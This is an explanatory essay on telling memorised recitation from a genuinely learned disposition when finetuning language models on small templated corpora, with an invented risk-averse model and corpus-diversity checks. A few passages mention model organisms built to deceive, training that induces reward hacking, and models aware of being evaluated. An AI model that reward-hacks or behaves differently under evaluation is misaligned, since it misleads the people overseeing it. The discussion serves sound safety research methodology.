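# Memorisation versus generalisation in finetuning on small templated datasets: telling recitation from a learned disposition

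## What recitation is and what it is mistaken for

A language model is a program that continues text, and finetuning means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text. Researchers use finetuning to give a model a belief, preference or habit that they want to study. One easy way to produce the text is to write a few passages with gaps and fill the gaps with different names and numbers until there are a few hundred documents. If the finetuned model then answers questions in line with the documents, it may have generalised from them and acquired a tendency that extends beyond their wording, or it may have memorised them and be reciting them.

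Suppose that a researcher wants a model that prefers safe choices to gambles. She writes six templates, of which one reads:

> NAME, a JOB from CITY, wondered whether to put SUM into VENTURE. The right decision was not to invest. A certain gain is worth more than a larger gain that may never arrive, and nobody should risk money they would miss. NAME put the money in a savings account instead and slept better for it. In any choice between a safe option and a gamble, the safe option is the right one, however large the prize.

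The words in capitals are slots, and the rest is fixed text. She fills each template 50 times and has a templated corpus of 300 documents, each about 120 tokens long (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Some 100 of those tokens are fixed text and 20 fill the slots. Two of the documents begin like this:

> Marta Oliveira, a retired nurse from Porto, wondered whether to put 4,000 euros into a friend's chain of coffee bars. The right decision was to leave it well alone. ...

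> Tom Becker, a bus driver from Leeds, wondered whether to put 9,500 pounds into a start-up that sells electric scooters. The right decision was to leave it well alone. ...

The researcher trains the model on the corpus and asks it whether to put 6,000 dollars into a brother-in-law's food truck. It answers: "The right decision was to leave it well alone. A certain gain is worth more than a larger gain that may never arrive, and nobody should stake money they would miss." A grader marks the answer as cautious. After forty such questions, she reports that the model is risk-averse.

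The researcher may have a cautious model, or she may have a model that memorised one sentence and repeats it whenever somebody mentions money and a venture. The sentence's past tense is a slight sign of memorisation, since the user has not decided anything yet. But a grader looking for caution will overlook the tense, and a template written in the present tense would not have left even that sign.

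### Training and decoding

At each position in a document, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that does come next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that this token becomes more probable. For a document of tokens x₁ to x_T, the quantity that training reduces is the loss

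L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}),

which reaches zero only when the model is certain of every token in advance. Nothing in the formula refers to caution. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, make a similar remark about pretraining, the first and far larger round of training: its objective is to predict the next word in human documents, and accurate statements by the model about itself are no part of it.

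An epoch is one full pass over the corpus. Over five epochs, the model in the example trains on Marta Oliveira's document five times, but it trains on the fixed text around her name 250 times, because fifty documents share it. A model that only memorised the fixed text would bring the loss close to zero on 100 of every 120 tokens. A general disposition toward caution would help it predict only a few of those words. The model may still acquire such a disposition, but the loss can fall a long way without one.

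Many researchers finetune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, BA, to a weight matrix W. The inner dimension shared by B and A is called the rank. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 64, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a typical current recipe, which trains a rank-64 LoRA on Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, using next-token prediction on generated documents for one epoch.

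A trained model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding method uses them to produce an answer. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same question gets the same answer each time. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how often less probable tokens are drawn (at temperature 1 the probabilities are unchanged). If the template's next token is the most probable at every step, even by a small margin, greedy decoding reproduces the whole template and doesn't show what else the model might have written.

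### Three kinds of memorisation and a case between them

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, distinguish three things that people call memorisation, and each has its own test.

Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce an exact sequence of training tokens. To test for it, a researcher gives the model the first part of a training document and checks whether the model produces the rest. For example, if a training document begins "Marta Oliveira, a retired nurse from Porto, wondered whether" and the model completes it from those words without error, the model has memorised the document verbatim.

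Factual memorisation means that the model has learned what a text says well enough to express it in other words. It can be tested with a question whose answer appears only in the training documents. Asked what became of Marta Oliveira's 4,000 euros, the model might reply, in wording not found in those documents, that she kept the money in the bank and never bought into the café business.

In stylistic memorisation, the model reproduces the format and favourite phrases of its training documents, but with different content. Asked whether sixty is too old to take up the violin, it might reply, "The right decision was to start at once. A small effort today is worth more than a larger effort that may never arrive." No training document recommends starting anything at once, but the reply clearly has the documents' cadence.

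The three can occur together, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that models very often learn facts and styles without being able to reproduce any document that contains them. It is less clear whether a model can reproduce a document without learning its facts or style. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, holds that a model which has memorised a text describing a fact has also memorised the fact, though in a low-level form. That must be true in a limited sense, since the fact can be read from the output. But reciting the text is weak evidence of whether the model can use the fact for anything else, and in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' training runs, the conditions that favoured verbatim memorisation were not always those that favoured factual memorisation.

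Their scheme doesn't clearly classify one case that templated corpora produce all the time. Suppose the model writes: "Ingrid Solberg, a dentist from Bergen, wondered whether to put 12,000 kroner into a racehorse. The right decision was to leave it well alone." No training document contains this whole passage, so it fails the test for verbatim memorisation, although its second sentence passes. It is not factual memorisation either, because the corpus contains no fact about Ingrid Solberg. Under the definitions it might count as stylistic memorisation, but "stylistic" seems too weak a word for a passage that matches fifty training documents word for word outside the slots.

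Other papers classify similar cases differently. *SoK* defines verbatim memorisation broadly enough to include text with some words replaced by synonyms. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for outputs that keep the grammatical pattern of a training text but change numbers or swap in synonyms. They found between 0.8 and 3.1 per cent more texts memorised in this softer sense than in the verbatim one. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), by contrast, points out that a model can learn a pattern, such as a list of numbered chapters, and use it to produce a sequence it never saw. It questions whether such a sequence is truly memorised.

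That doubt is reasonable if the question is which documents a model has stored, but it hardly matters if the question is whether the model is cautious. All the words that a grader would score as cautious are in the fixed text, not in the new name or the racehorse. The model has generalised to the extent of learning that a name goes in that position, but this is knowledge of the template. The Solberg passage is therefore recitation, meaning output that reproduces training text word for word or with only the slots changed.

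### What a disposition claim predicts

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones unlike the training text. To call the finetuned model risk-averse is therefore to predict how it will behave in situations the 300 documents don't cover. For example, it should lean towards a fixed salary over a larger commission, and it should choose a prudent default when asked to write software for a pension fund. It should also do these things in wording that doesn't come from any of the six templates.

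The two readings can even imply opposite answers. Suppose a user whose savings are already in a racehorse asks whether to move them into a savings account. A cautious adviser would say yes, but an answer that repeats the stored sentence, "leave it well alone", advises the user to keep the money in the horse.

Researchers who implant beliefs in models have come to the same requirement. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ask whether their methods produce genuine belief or "mere parroting". They trained one model on documents in which cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F, then had it write code for a smart oven and estimate the maintenance budget of bakeries. The false temperature should affect both tasks if the model believes it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use "believes" to mean that the model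 behaves as if it believes. This definition is sensible and avoids disputes about what goes on inside the model, but it is only as demanding as the range of situations tested. If every test question resembles the training template, a model that is only reciting will also behave as if it believes.

A learned disposition should affect a model's answers only where it is relevant. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measures a model's preference for an animal as the probability that it names the animal next when a prompt asks for a favourite. The paper also measures that probability on arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where the animal would be out of place, to check that training has not raised it everywhere. The cautious model needs a similar check. If it advises against even a purchase with almost no risk, such as a bicycle bell, then what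 it has learned is not risk aversion.

Finetuned behaviour can also generalise partially. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that finetuning models on liberal or conservative conversations shifted their answers less as the questions moved further in meaning from the training data, though the shift still influenced a downstream task. A careful claim about a trained behaviour such as caution would therefore include how far that behaviour extends beyond the templates.

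### The confound

A confound is a second factor that varies along with the one under study and could produce the same result. In the example, the researcher wants to know whether finetuning made the model cautious, but finetuning also made a particular cautious sentence more probable. Either change would raise her score, so she cannot tell from the score alone which one did.

The usual precaution is to put the same forty questions to the starting model, the model as it was before finetuning. If the starting model is less cautious, she can rule out that the caution was there all along. Many chat models are wary about money anyway, so this check is useful, but it does not separate a disposition from recitation, because the starting model has neither.

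Berglund and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictitious chatbot, Pangolin, that answers in German. A model can give the same German reply because the prompt tells it to, because the prompt exactly matches a training example it has memorised, or because it has connected the prompt with a training document that shares no keywords with it ("The Pangolin AI answers in German"). In their experiments, which used GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, it was hard to get a model to make the third kind of connection. When the finetuning set repeated each description unchanged, the model carried out the described behaviour about 0 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for a model without finetuning. Replacing a tenth of the repetitions with paraphrases raised the rate clearly above that baseline. Those models are old and the percentages may not carry over to current ones, but the experiment shows that training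 on a description of a behaviour need not produce the behaviour.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, measured how a template can itself act as a cue. They finetuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact, such as the country a place belongs to, always came in one grammatical pattern. The 13-billion-parameter chat version then gave the expected answer to 94 per cent of prompts in the training wording, and to 93 per cent when antonyms reversed their meaning. The figure fell to 40 per cent when prompts used the pattern of a different kind of fact. However, the answers were short facts, many of which the model had probably met in pretraining, and it still reached 84 per cent on paraphrases of the familiar kind. The result is evidence that the form of a prompt can trigger an answer, which is the mechanism that would be needed to explain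 the food-truck reply, but it does not show a model reciting whole passages.

Models do sometimes generalise widely from narrow training, so recitation is not the default explanation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) lists an earlier finding that models trained only to pick the risky option in two-way choices could afterwards describe themselves as risky, which is close to the invented example. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a stranger finding, that training a model to give bird names from the nineteenth century led it to behave more generally as if it lived then. Behaviour like that is hard to explain as a repeated training sentence, and the researcher with the food-truck answer has no comparable evidence.

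### Who trains on such corpora, and why

Much of the research that finetunes models to give them a trait is about AI safety. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a trait so that they can study it. The 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued for building them as laboratory demonstrations of dangerous failures, partly because a method for catching deception is easiest to test on a model known to deceive. But if the model only recites a memorised sentence, a method can pass the test by finding that sentence, so passing does not show that the method can detect deception.

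Synthetic document finetuning, or SDF, is a common way to build such models. A language model writes many documents, such as news items, textbook pages and blog posts, that take some claim for granted, and researchers finetune another model on them. Some SDF studies draw conclusions about dispositions. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports that training on documents that discuss a model's tendency to exploit flaws in how it is scored, without demonstrating it, can increase or decrease that behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic documents about a model's intended values to shape what it learns from later training.

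A templated corpus is the most basic of these. One person can write it in an afternoon, without a generation pipeline. The writer also knows exactly how often each sentence and name occurs, which is very hard to establish for ordinary web text. Research on memory also uses templates for reasons like these. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention *TOFU*, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank documents for studying how to remove knowledge from a model, and a widely used set of synthetic biographies that is nearly as formulaic.

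Templated corpora resemble those used in SDF but are much smaller and less varied, so SDF results may not carry over to them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents for each implanted fact, and Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 for the models they trained on a single fact. The pipeline in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* starts with 75 document types for each key fact and 40 ideas for each type, which makes 3,000 ideas per fact before it writes any documents. The invented corpus has six texts. No published experiment seems to vary the number of templates, documents and epochs and the decoding method together on a corpus of this kind, so predictions about a model trained on one are partly inferences from experiments on larger and more varied collections.

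## Checking how varied the training corpus is

The 300 documents of the invented corpus contain 36,000 tokens, of which 30,000 are fixed text. The fixed text comes from six templates with 100 fixed tokens each, so only 600 of these tokens are distinct, counting each position in a template once. Each fixed sentence appears 50 times in one epoch and 250 times in five. The slots supply the other 6,000 tokens. Even if no name, sum or venture were repeated, the corpus would contain only 6,600 tokens of distinct text, less than a fifth of its total.

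Adding slot values wouldn't fix this. If she filled each template 500 times instead of 50, she would have 3,000 documents and 360,000 tokens, but five-sixths of those tokens would still come from the same six passages, and each fixed sentence would occur 500 times per epoch. If she kept 300 documents and used more unusual names, the fixed text wouldn't change. To vary the fixed text, she has to write new templates. With twelve templates filled 25 times each, she would still have 300 documents, but with twice as much distinct fixed text and half as many repetitions of each fixed sentence.

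Extra slot values could even make recitation easier to trigger. If Marta Oliveira appeared in every document, the model could learn to give the advice only after her name. When fifty different names, jobs and cities precede the same advice, none of them helps to predict it, and the only cue left is the wording around the slots. This is an inference from how training works, and nobody seems to have tested it on such a corpus. It would explain why a stranger's question about a food truck was enough to make the model recite the whole sentence.

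### Measuring repetition before training

Someone who wrote the templates can do this count on paper. A corpus from a language model or a colleague's earlier project has to be measured on a laptop, which takes a few minutes.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the distinct n-gram ratio is the number of different n-grams in a corpus divided by the total number. A document of 120 tokens contains 116 five-token runs, so the invented corpus has 34,800 of them. In a document laid out like the investment template, about 80 of the 116 contain no slot text and are the same in all fifty copies. The other 36 include at least part of a slot and may differ in every copy. The corpus therefore has at most 6 × 80 + 300 × 36 = 11,280 different five-token runs, a ratio of 0.32. For 300 documents written independently by different people, the ratio would normally be close to 1.

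This ratio can be misleading. It is almost the same, 0.31, for the enlarged corpus of 3,000 documents, although each sentence occurs ten times as often there. It also depends heavily on n. No stretch of fixed text in the investment template is as long as 50 tokens, so every 50-token run includes part of a slot, and the ratio at n = 50 could be 1. A search for duplicate documents would also find nothing, because the slots make all 300 different. It is safer to calculate the ratio at several lengths, such as 5, 10 and 20, and to print the most frequent runs with their counts, since a ten-token run that occurs exactly 50 times in 300 documents is clear evidence of a template.

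Compressing the corpus is a quick second check on its variety. A program such as gzip replaces a string that has already occurred with a short pointer to the earlier occurrence, so the compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) rises with repetition. Ordinary English prose has a ratio of roughly two to three. The templated corpus should have a ratio several times higher, because once each template has appeared, the program stores little more for each new document than its slot values and a few pointers. For comparison, the researcher should compress the same quantity of ordinary text with the same program. However, gzip searches only the preceding 32 kilobytes, or about sixty documents of this length. That is enough for six templates in random order, but a corpus with several hundred templates needs a program with a longer range, such as xz.

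Neither figure measures how the repetition is distributed. For that, she can compare documents in pairs and calculate what share of one document's n-grams also occurs in the other. Two documents from the same template share 80 of their 116 five-token runs, or 69 per cent, while two from different templates share almost none. The average over all pairs is misleadingly low, at about 11 per cent, because only 7,350 of the 44,850 pairs come from the same template. Each document's highest overlap with any other is more informative, and here it is 69 per cent for every document. If she then groups all documents that overlap by more than half, she gets six groups, which is a better measure of the corpus's variety than its total of 300 documents.

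Such a grouping can miss paraphrases, because they may follow one outline closely and still share few exact runs of text. Recording the number of outlines in a generated corpus is therefore also useful. The training set of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, for example, had 66. Texts can also share a grammatical pattern without sharing words, and finding those patterns requires comparing parts of speech.

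The researcher should run the same comparison between the test questions and the corpus, once on the original text and once with every sum and venture replaced by its slot label. "Should I put 6,000 dollars into my brother-in-law's food truck?" shares no five-token run with any training document, so its overlap is zero. After the replacement, both the question and the corpus contain "put SUM into VENTURE". If all forty of her questions contain that masked phrase, they all test the same situation.

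Some researchers build this separation into their data. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, using a pool of templates for each attribute, such as birthplace or employer. For each person, they randomly split the pool into training templates and evaluation templates. An evaluation template such as "X is a native of Y" might appear many times in the training data, but never with that person's name, so the model could not score well by repeating a stored sentence. They describe knowledge as information abstracted from the form in which it appeared in training, and their split lets them measure knowledge in this sense.

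The cautious-adviser study could borrow the idea by writing eight templates and training on six. The other two would show whether the advice survives a change of wording, though still for the same sort of decision. Berglund and colleagues had to prevent a different leak. Their training documents described a chatbot's behaviour but were not supposed to contain examples of it, because those were reserved for the test. They checked the paraphrases by hand to make sure none included an example.

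### Templates that nobody wrote

A researcher who has a language model write her documents may end up with a templated corpus without knowing it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, once found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data, even though a capable model had written the documents and the researchers considered them high quality. Reading five documents before starting the full run is sensible, but it wouldn't reveal this problem, because a single document that mentions a Sarah Chen looks normal. The repetition is visible only in a count over the whole corpus.

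The cause is called mode collapse. When a language model gets nearly the same request thousands of times, it keeps giving the same few answers. To remedy this, Apollo added a prompt section listing names and phrases to avoid, and gave the model randomly generated names to use.

Using random names gets rid of Sarah Chen, but in the terms of the invented corpus it only adds slot values. If Sarah Chen was usually a sceptical analyst quoted by a reporter in the third paragraph, the documents would still have a sceptical analyst quoted there under other names. A repeated name is a useful warning because it is easy to search for. The next step after finding one is to look at the most frequent ten-token runs that contain no name.

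Many pipelines list document types and ideas before any writing starts. This varies the prompts, but the resulting documents may still be alike, and the only way to find out is to measure the finished corpus.

### How wording affects what a model can use

Zucchet and colleagues adapted their biographies from an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). For that experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one sentence per attribute, and trained a small model from scratch on the biographies. Then they finetuned it on questions about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it with the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies were also in its training data.

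Changing only the biographies changed the accuracy from almost nothing to almost perfect:

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|
| One, with the attributes in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five in different wordings, attributes in the same order | 41% |
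| Five in different wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

The model in the top row had memorised the biographies. When it continued one, it predicted the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, could not answer the questions either. Birth dates were a partial exception, with 33 per cent of answers correct, and the birth date was the only attribute that always came directly after the name.

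To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's attributes from the model's internal activations at different points in the biography. When the model had seen one biography per person, the classifier's accuracy for the employer was only 2 per cent until the token just before the employer, where it rose to nearly 100 per cent. When the model had seen five shuffled wordings of each biography, accuracy was nearly 100 per cent straight after the person's name. Only the model trained on varied wordings had learned where each person works, while the other had learned which employer follows a particular birth date, university and subject.

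In a templated corpus, the same words always come before the cautious advice. If training works as it did with one biography per person, the model won't give that advice when a question leads up to a gamble in different words. This is a guess by analogy, since Allen-Zhu and Li studied facts about people.

Six templates may be too few, even though five wordings were enough for 96.6 per cent accuracy in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Their model saw five wordings for each of 100,000 people, and then some 300,000 questions with answers, which taught it how to use a biography. It also only had to retrieve facts that the text stated outright. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions in with the biographies from the start, accuracy reached 86.6 per cent even with a single biography per person. This suggests that examples of how to use stored text can make it usable, as varied wording can. The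 invented corpus has little varied wording and no such examples.

Berglund and colleagues tested behaviour, which is closer to the subject of the cautious-adviser study, and used a comparable amount of repetition. In their simplest experiment, they finetuned GPT-3 for up to five epochs on 300 identical copies of one sentence for each of seven fictitious chatbots. Across 100 questions per chatbot, it behaved as described at most 6 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent before finetuning, and one epoch gave a better result than five. They attribute even the small gain over the 2 per cent baseline to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

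ChatGPT then wrote 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the success rate rose to 17 per cent after one epoch of training. That is a real effect, but the model still failed about five times in six.

The same work compares acting on a description with recalling it. Given enough data, even the smallest models learned to describe a chatbot's behaviour correctly nearly every time when asked in an unfamiliar way, but they improved much less at behaving that way themselves. A model trained on the cautious templates might likewise state correctly that the safe option is the right one and then choose the gamble, and testing whether it can state the rule would not detect this.

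### The corpus experiments of Slocum and colleagues

The most direct evidence on corpora for implanting beliefs is in the appendix to *Believe It or Not*. Slocum and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.3 70B to believe false facts and varied the training documents in several ways.

One experiment varied the number of different prompts used to generate the corpus while keeping its size at 40,000 documents. At the low end, a single prompt produced paraphrases of a several-paragraph description of the false fact and its background. At the high end, many prompts produced documents of many kinds. The number of prompts made hardly any difference when the model was asked directly about the fact, but more prompts greatly improved the results on tests of whether the fact affected other things, such as estimates that depend on it.

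This is probably the most important finding for anyone who works with templates. Direct questions are the natural first test, but a monotonous corpus does about as well on them as a varied one. The forty questions about money and ventures are direct questions, so a high score on them would be unsurprising even if the corpus were too uniform to have changed anything else. The comparison also understates the problem, because 40,000 paraphrases by a language model are still far more varied than six passages with slots.

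Another experiment used sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The model typically began to favour the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens at about 500 tokens per document. With 10,000 documents, belief in the more plausible facts was already high on direct questions and multiple-choice tests. With more documents, belief kept growing for facts that contradict basic knowledge, and on a harder test.

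The invented corpus is far below this range. Its 36,000 tokens are about one twenty-eighth of the lower limit, and the 180,000 tokens seen over five epochs are less than a fifth of it. The smallest set that Slocum and colleagues tried, at about 250,000 tokens, is seven times as large as the templated corpus. A preference for caution might need less training than a false fact about the world, because the model has nothing to unlearn and may already lean that way. If it does, less of the caution it shows after finetuning would be due to the finetuning.

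Some of their other results favour templates. They started from poor documents with vague statements, contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had a model revise them for one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent with each other and direct in stating the fact helped substantially, while making them realistic mattered much less. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, or removing them, made no clear difference. Templates are consistent and can be as direct as their writer wants, and it matters little whether Marta Oliveira is convincing, but they lack the variety that made a difference on the indirect tests.

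The kind of document also had an effect. Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic documents with an equal number of tokens of plain explanatory text stating the same false fact, and the synthetic documents worked better. The investment template is closer to the plain text, since it tells a three-line story and states the moral.

### Cases in which repetition was enough

Other results suggest that training on a small corpus for many epochs can instil a belief. Slocum and colleagues also compared corpora of different sizes while fixing the number of training steps, so a model with fewer documents trained on each of them more often. They could cut the number of different documents substantially without weakening belief in the more plausible facts, but not in the implausible ones. For one implausible fact, belief on open-ended questions fell from 80 to 50 per cent when the model trained on 2,000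 documents for about twenty epochs instead of 40,000 documents for one.

Apollo Research found something similar when it compared one, three, five and seven epochs at a fixed budget of about 20 million tokens. In several experiments, three epochs changed behaviour the most, although the model saw fewer different documents than in one epoch. So repeating documents is not harmful in itself, and some repetition may well help.

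But the repeated units in these experiments were whole documents from a varied collection. Two thousand generated documents contain about a million tokens and presumably hundreds of ways of bringing up the fact. A model trained on each document twenty times still sees the fact in far more settings than the six in the templated corpus. The templated corpus repeats those six settings even within a single epoch, and more epochs multiply the repetition.

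*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. The researchers made models memorise meaningless text, then tried to make use of what the models had memorised. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as mother and child, and joined each pair with an arbitrary token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on these strings for 20 epochs. They then trained it for one epoch on 50 of the pairs from each relation, this time with an ordinary question ("Who is Gene Finley's mother?").

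The model gave the right name in answer to questions with unfamiliar wording 36 per cent of the time after the first phase and 76 per cent after the second. With ten different questions in the second phase instead of one, it did so 91 per cent of the time. The model also answered questions about pairs left out of the second phase, and questions in languages it had not trained on. The result held for eight models from four families.

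More rote learning led to better generalisation in a run on 100 facts about authors. The researchers applied the same second phase after different amounts of memorisation. Accuracy on new wordings was 35 per cent after three epochs of memorising, 89 per cent after six and 98 per cent after ten. If this held generally, avoiding repetition would make generalisation worse.

The scoring makes the first set of results look a little better than they are. Wu and colleagues let the model write 50 tokens and counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in them. When they instead measured the probability of the name as the immediate continuation of a new wording, the average rose only from about 0 to 0.17 in the second phase. Both measures still show an improvement, which contradicts the idea that memorised text is useful only for recitation.

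It also seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models memorised biographies perfectly and then learned nothing usable from questions about half of the people. The position of the facts may explain the difference. In Wu and colleagues' strings, the name to remember comes straight after the subject and one fixed token. In the biographies, the employer comes after four other sentences, which the model used to predict it. Models trained on one biography per person did best on the birth date, which directly followed the name. Wu and colleagues also started with models that had already learned what a mother is, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li trained theirs from scratch. Neither group tested whether these differences explain the results.

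The second phase matters for the cautious adviser because Wu and colleagues' model learned to use its memorised pairs through further training with meaningful questions. The researcher with 300 templated documents stops after the equivalent of the first phase. She might be able to build on the memorised advice later with a few varied examples of cautious decisions, which would be worth trying. Until then, the rote-learning result gives her no reason to think that the model has learned more than the sentence. Wu and colleagues' task was also to produce a stored name in reply to a new question, and Berglund and colleagues found that this sort of recall is much easier for a model than changing what it does.

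### A few hundred documents

In a recent project, Sutradhar and Roger kept about 200 to 500 documents for each of their false facts, the size of the invented corpus, but it is easy to overstate what the project shows. They trained a single model on documents about up to ten thousand facts, and each document came with its fact in a tag in the prompt. They wanted the model to learn to believe whatever the tag contained, so they tested it by putting facts in the tag for which it had seen no documents.

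On simple questions, the model acted on such a fact 9 per cent of the time before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. These figures support the case for variety, because the number of different facts increased. They don't show whether 300 documents can implant one belief that the prompt doesn't mention, and Sutradhar and Roger trained their single-fact models on 10,000 documents.

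The corpus behind *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* is larger still, with 164,470 documents and about 90 million tokens for 11 key facts, or 2,500 times the length of the invented corpus. The project did not try smaller sizes and describes its corpus as similar in size to an earlier one, so this figure should not be treated as a minimum. *Synthetic continued pretraining* offers somewhat better evidence that more text helps when the text is new. It expanded 265 books totalling 1.3 million tokens into 455 million tokens of synthetic text and trained Llama 3 8B on the result. The model's accuracy on questions about the books rose log-linearly with the amount of synthetic text, meaning that each doubling raised accuracy by roughly the same amount.

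The templated corpus therefore differs from the successful cases in several ways. It has fewer tokens than any of the document sets that implanted a belief, and it repeats the same few sentences within each epoch. No later training shows the model how to apply what it has stored. The corpus is also meant to create a preference, while most of this evidence concerns facts, and Slocum and colleagues say that their experiments did not cover beliefs about what one ought to do. These differences do not prove that a model trained on the 300 documents is reciting. But a claim that it has learned caution would need better evidence than usual, because the corpus is at the unfavourable end of nearly every variable that researchers have tested.

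The easiest way to make the corpus more varied is to rewrite its texts. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small language model, which needs no knowledge of the subject, and they found that even shuffling sentences or translating into French helped. They also found that varied biographies for some of the people improved the answers about the others, so even a partial rewrite may help. For the invented corpus, such a model could turn each of the 300 filled-in templates into its own text in one afternoon. The distinct n-gram ratio would rise and the six groups would disappear.

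The rewritten corpus would still contain only six situations, and in the experiment with 40,000 documents, training on paraphrases alone worked well only for direct questions. To go further, the researcher has to write about other decisions, such as a surgeon choosing between two operations or a town deciding whether to insure its bridge, and use forms other than the short moral tale. She can't use the situations she adds to test whether the model's caution extends beyond its training, so she should choose which ones to hold back before she starts writing.

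## Following memorisation during training

Training on the 300 documents for five epochs takes only 188 updates with eight documents in each batch (the group used for one update of the weights). The model will probably have memorised most of the fixed text after a few dozen updates. Its choices between safe and risky options may change before that, after it or never, and the researcher can only find out which by taking measurements throughout training.

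### How the loss falls

At each token, training raises the score of the correct continuation by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. All fifty copies of the investment template have the same token after "The right decision was", so they all raise the same score, until p is close to 1 and the updates become small. The copies have different sums after "wondered whether to put". Each copy raises the score of its own sum and lowers the scores of the others, so the updates largely cancel, and the model ends up spreading its probability over the sums it has seen.

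The average loss hides this difference. Suppose the starting model has a loss of 2.5 nats (natural-log units) on a typical fixed token and 3 nats on a typical slot token. The average over a document with a hundred fixed tokens and twenty slot tokens is then 2.6. If training raises the probability of the fixed tokens to 99 per cent and does nothing for the slots, the average drops to 0.5. A loss of 0.5 on every token would mean a probability of 60 per cent for each, but here the fixed tokens are at 99 per cent and the slot tokens are at 5 per cent.

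The researcher built the corpus, so she can also calculate the lowest possible loss. Suppose she drew each of five slot values at random from a list of fifty. A new document from her templates then contains 5 × ln 50 + ln 6 = 21.4 nats of information that no model could predict, or 0.18 per token. The loss can go lower on the training documents, because the model can store facts such as Marta Oliveira being a nurse from Porto. Even a model that has stored everything can't predict which of the 300 documents is coming, which adds ln 300 = 5.7 nats to the loss on each document, or 0.05 per token. So a training loss of about 0.5 suggests that the model has learned the fixed text, and a loss well below 0.18 shows that it has memorised individual documents.

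*Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) reports the second pattern for models trained repeatedly on text from an artificial random source, for which the lowest possible loss on new text is known. In every run, the training loss fell far below that limit. The experiments also show that relying on one measure of memorisation can be misleading. Replacing some training tokens at random made the models reproduce more of their training text word for word, but in some settings it reduced the rise in held-out loss that comes with memorisation.

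A low average loss doesn't guarantee recitation. In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to reproduce exact texts. In some runs, the average loss was near zero but greedy decoding got hardly any tokens right. Greedy decoding always chooses the correct token if its probability is above 0.5, because no other token can have a higher one. Below 0.5, another token may be more probable, and one wrong token changes the context for everything after it. On random text, a single position accounted for 28 per cent of the failures.

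In a templated corpus, the weak positions are the slots. A wrong name in a slot should disrupt the text after it less than a wrong token did in Xu and colleagues' texts, because the same fixed text follows any name. The researcher knows which tokens are fixed and which fill slots, so she can record the loss on each kind separately.

### Validation sets that share the templates

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on other data. The standard way to detect this is to keep some data out of training as a validation set and watch for when the model's loss on that set starts to rise.

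If she holds out 60 of the 300 documents at random, the method fails. Every held-out document has the same fixed text as forty training documents, so the model is memorising 100 of the document's 120 tokens, and the validation loss will fall almost as far as the training loss. The validation loss may rise near the end, once the model has tied particular jobs and cities to particular names and confidently predicts the wrong ones for new people. But this rise comes from the slots, and the model may have memorised the templates several epochs earlier.

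A held-out template, like those in Zucchet and colleagues' split, is a better test. She could write a seventh template, or train six times, leaving out a different template each time, which is practical because each run takes only 188 updates. The loss on the held-out template should fall at first, as the model learns the subject and vocabulary, and then rise as the model assigns too much probability to the wording it has seen. One or two filled copies of the held-out template are enough, because fifty would still test only one passage.

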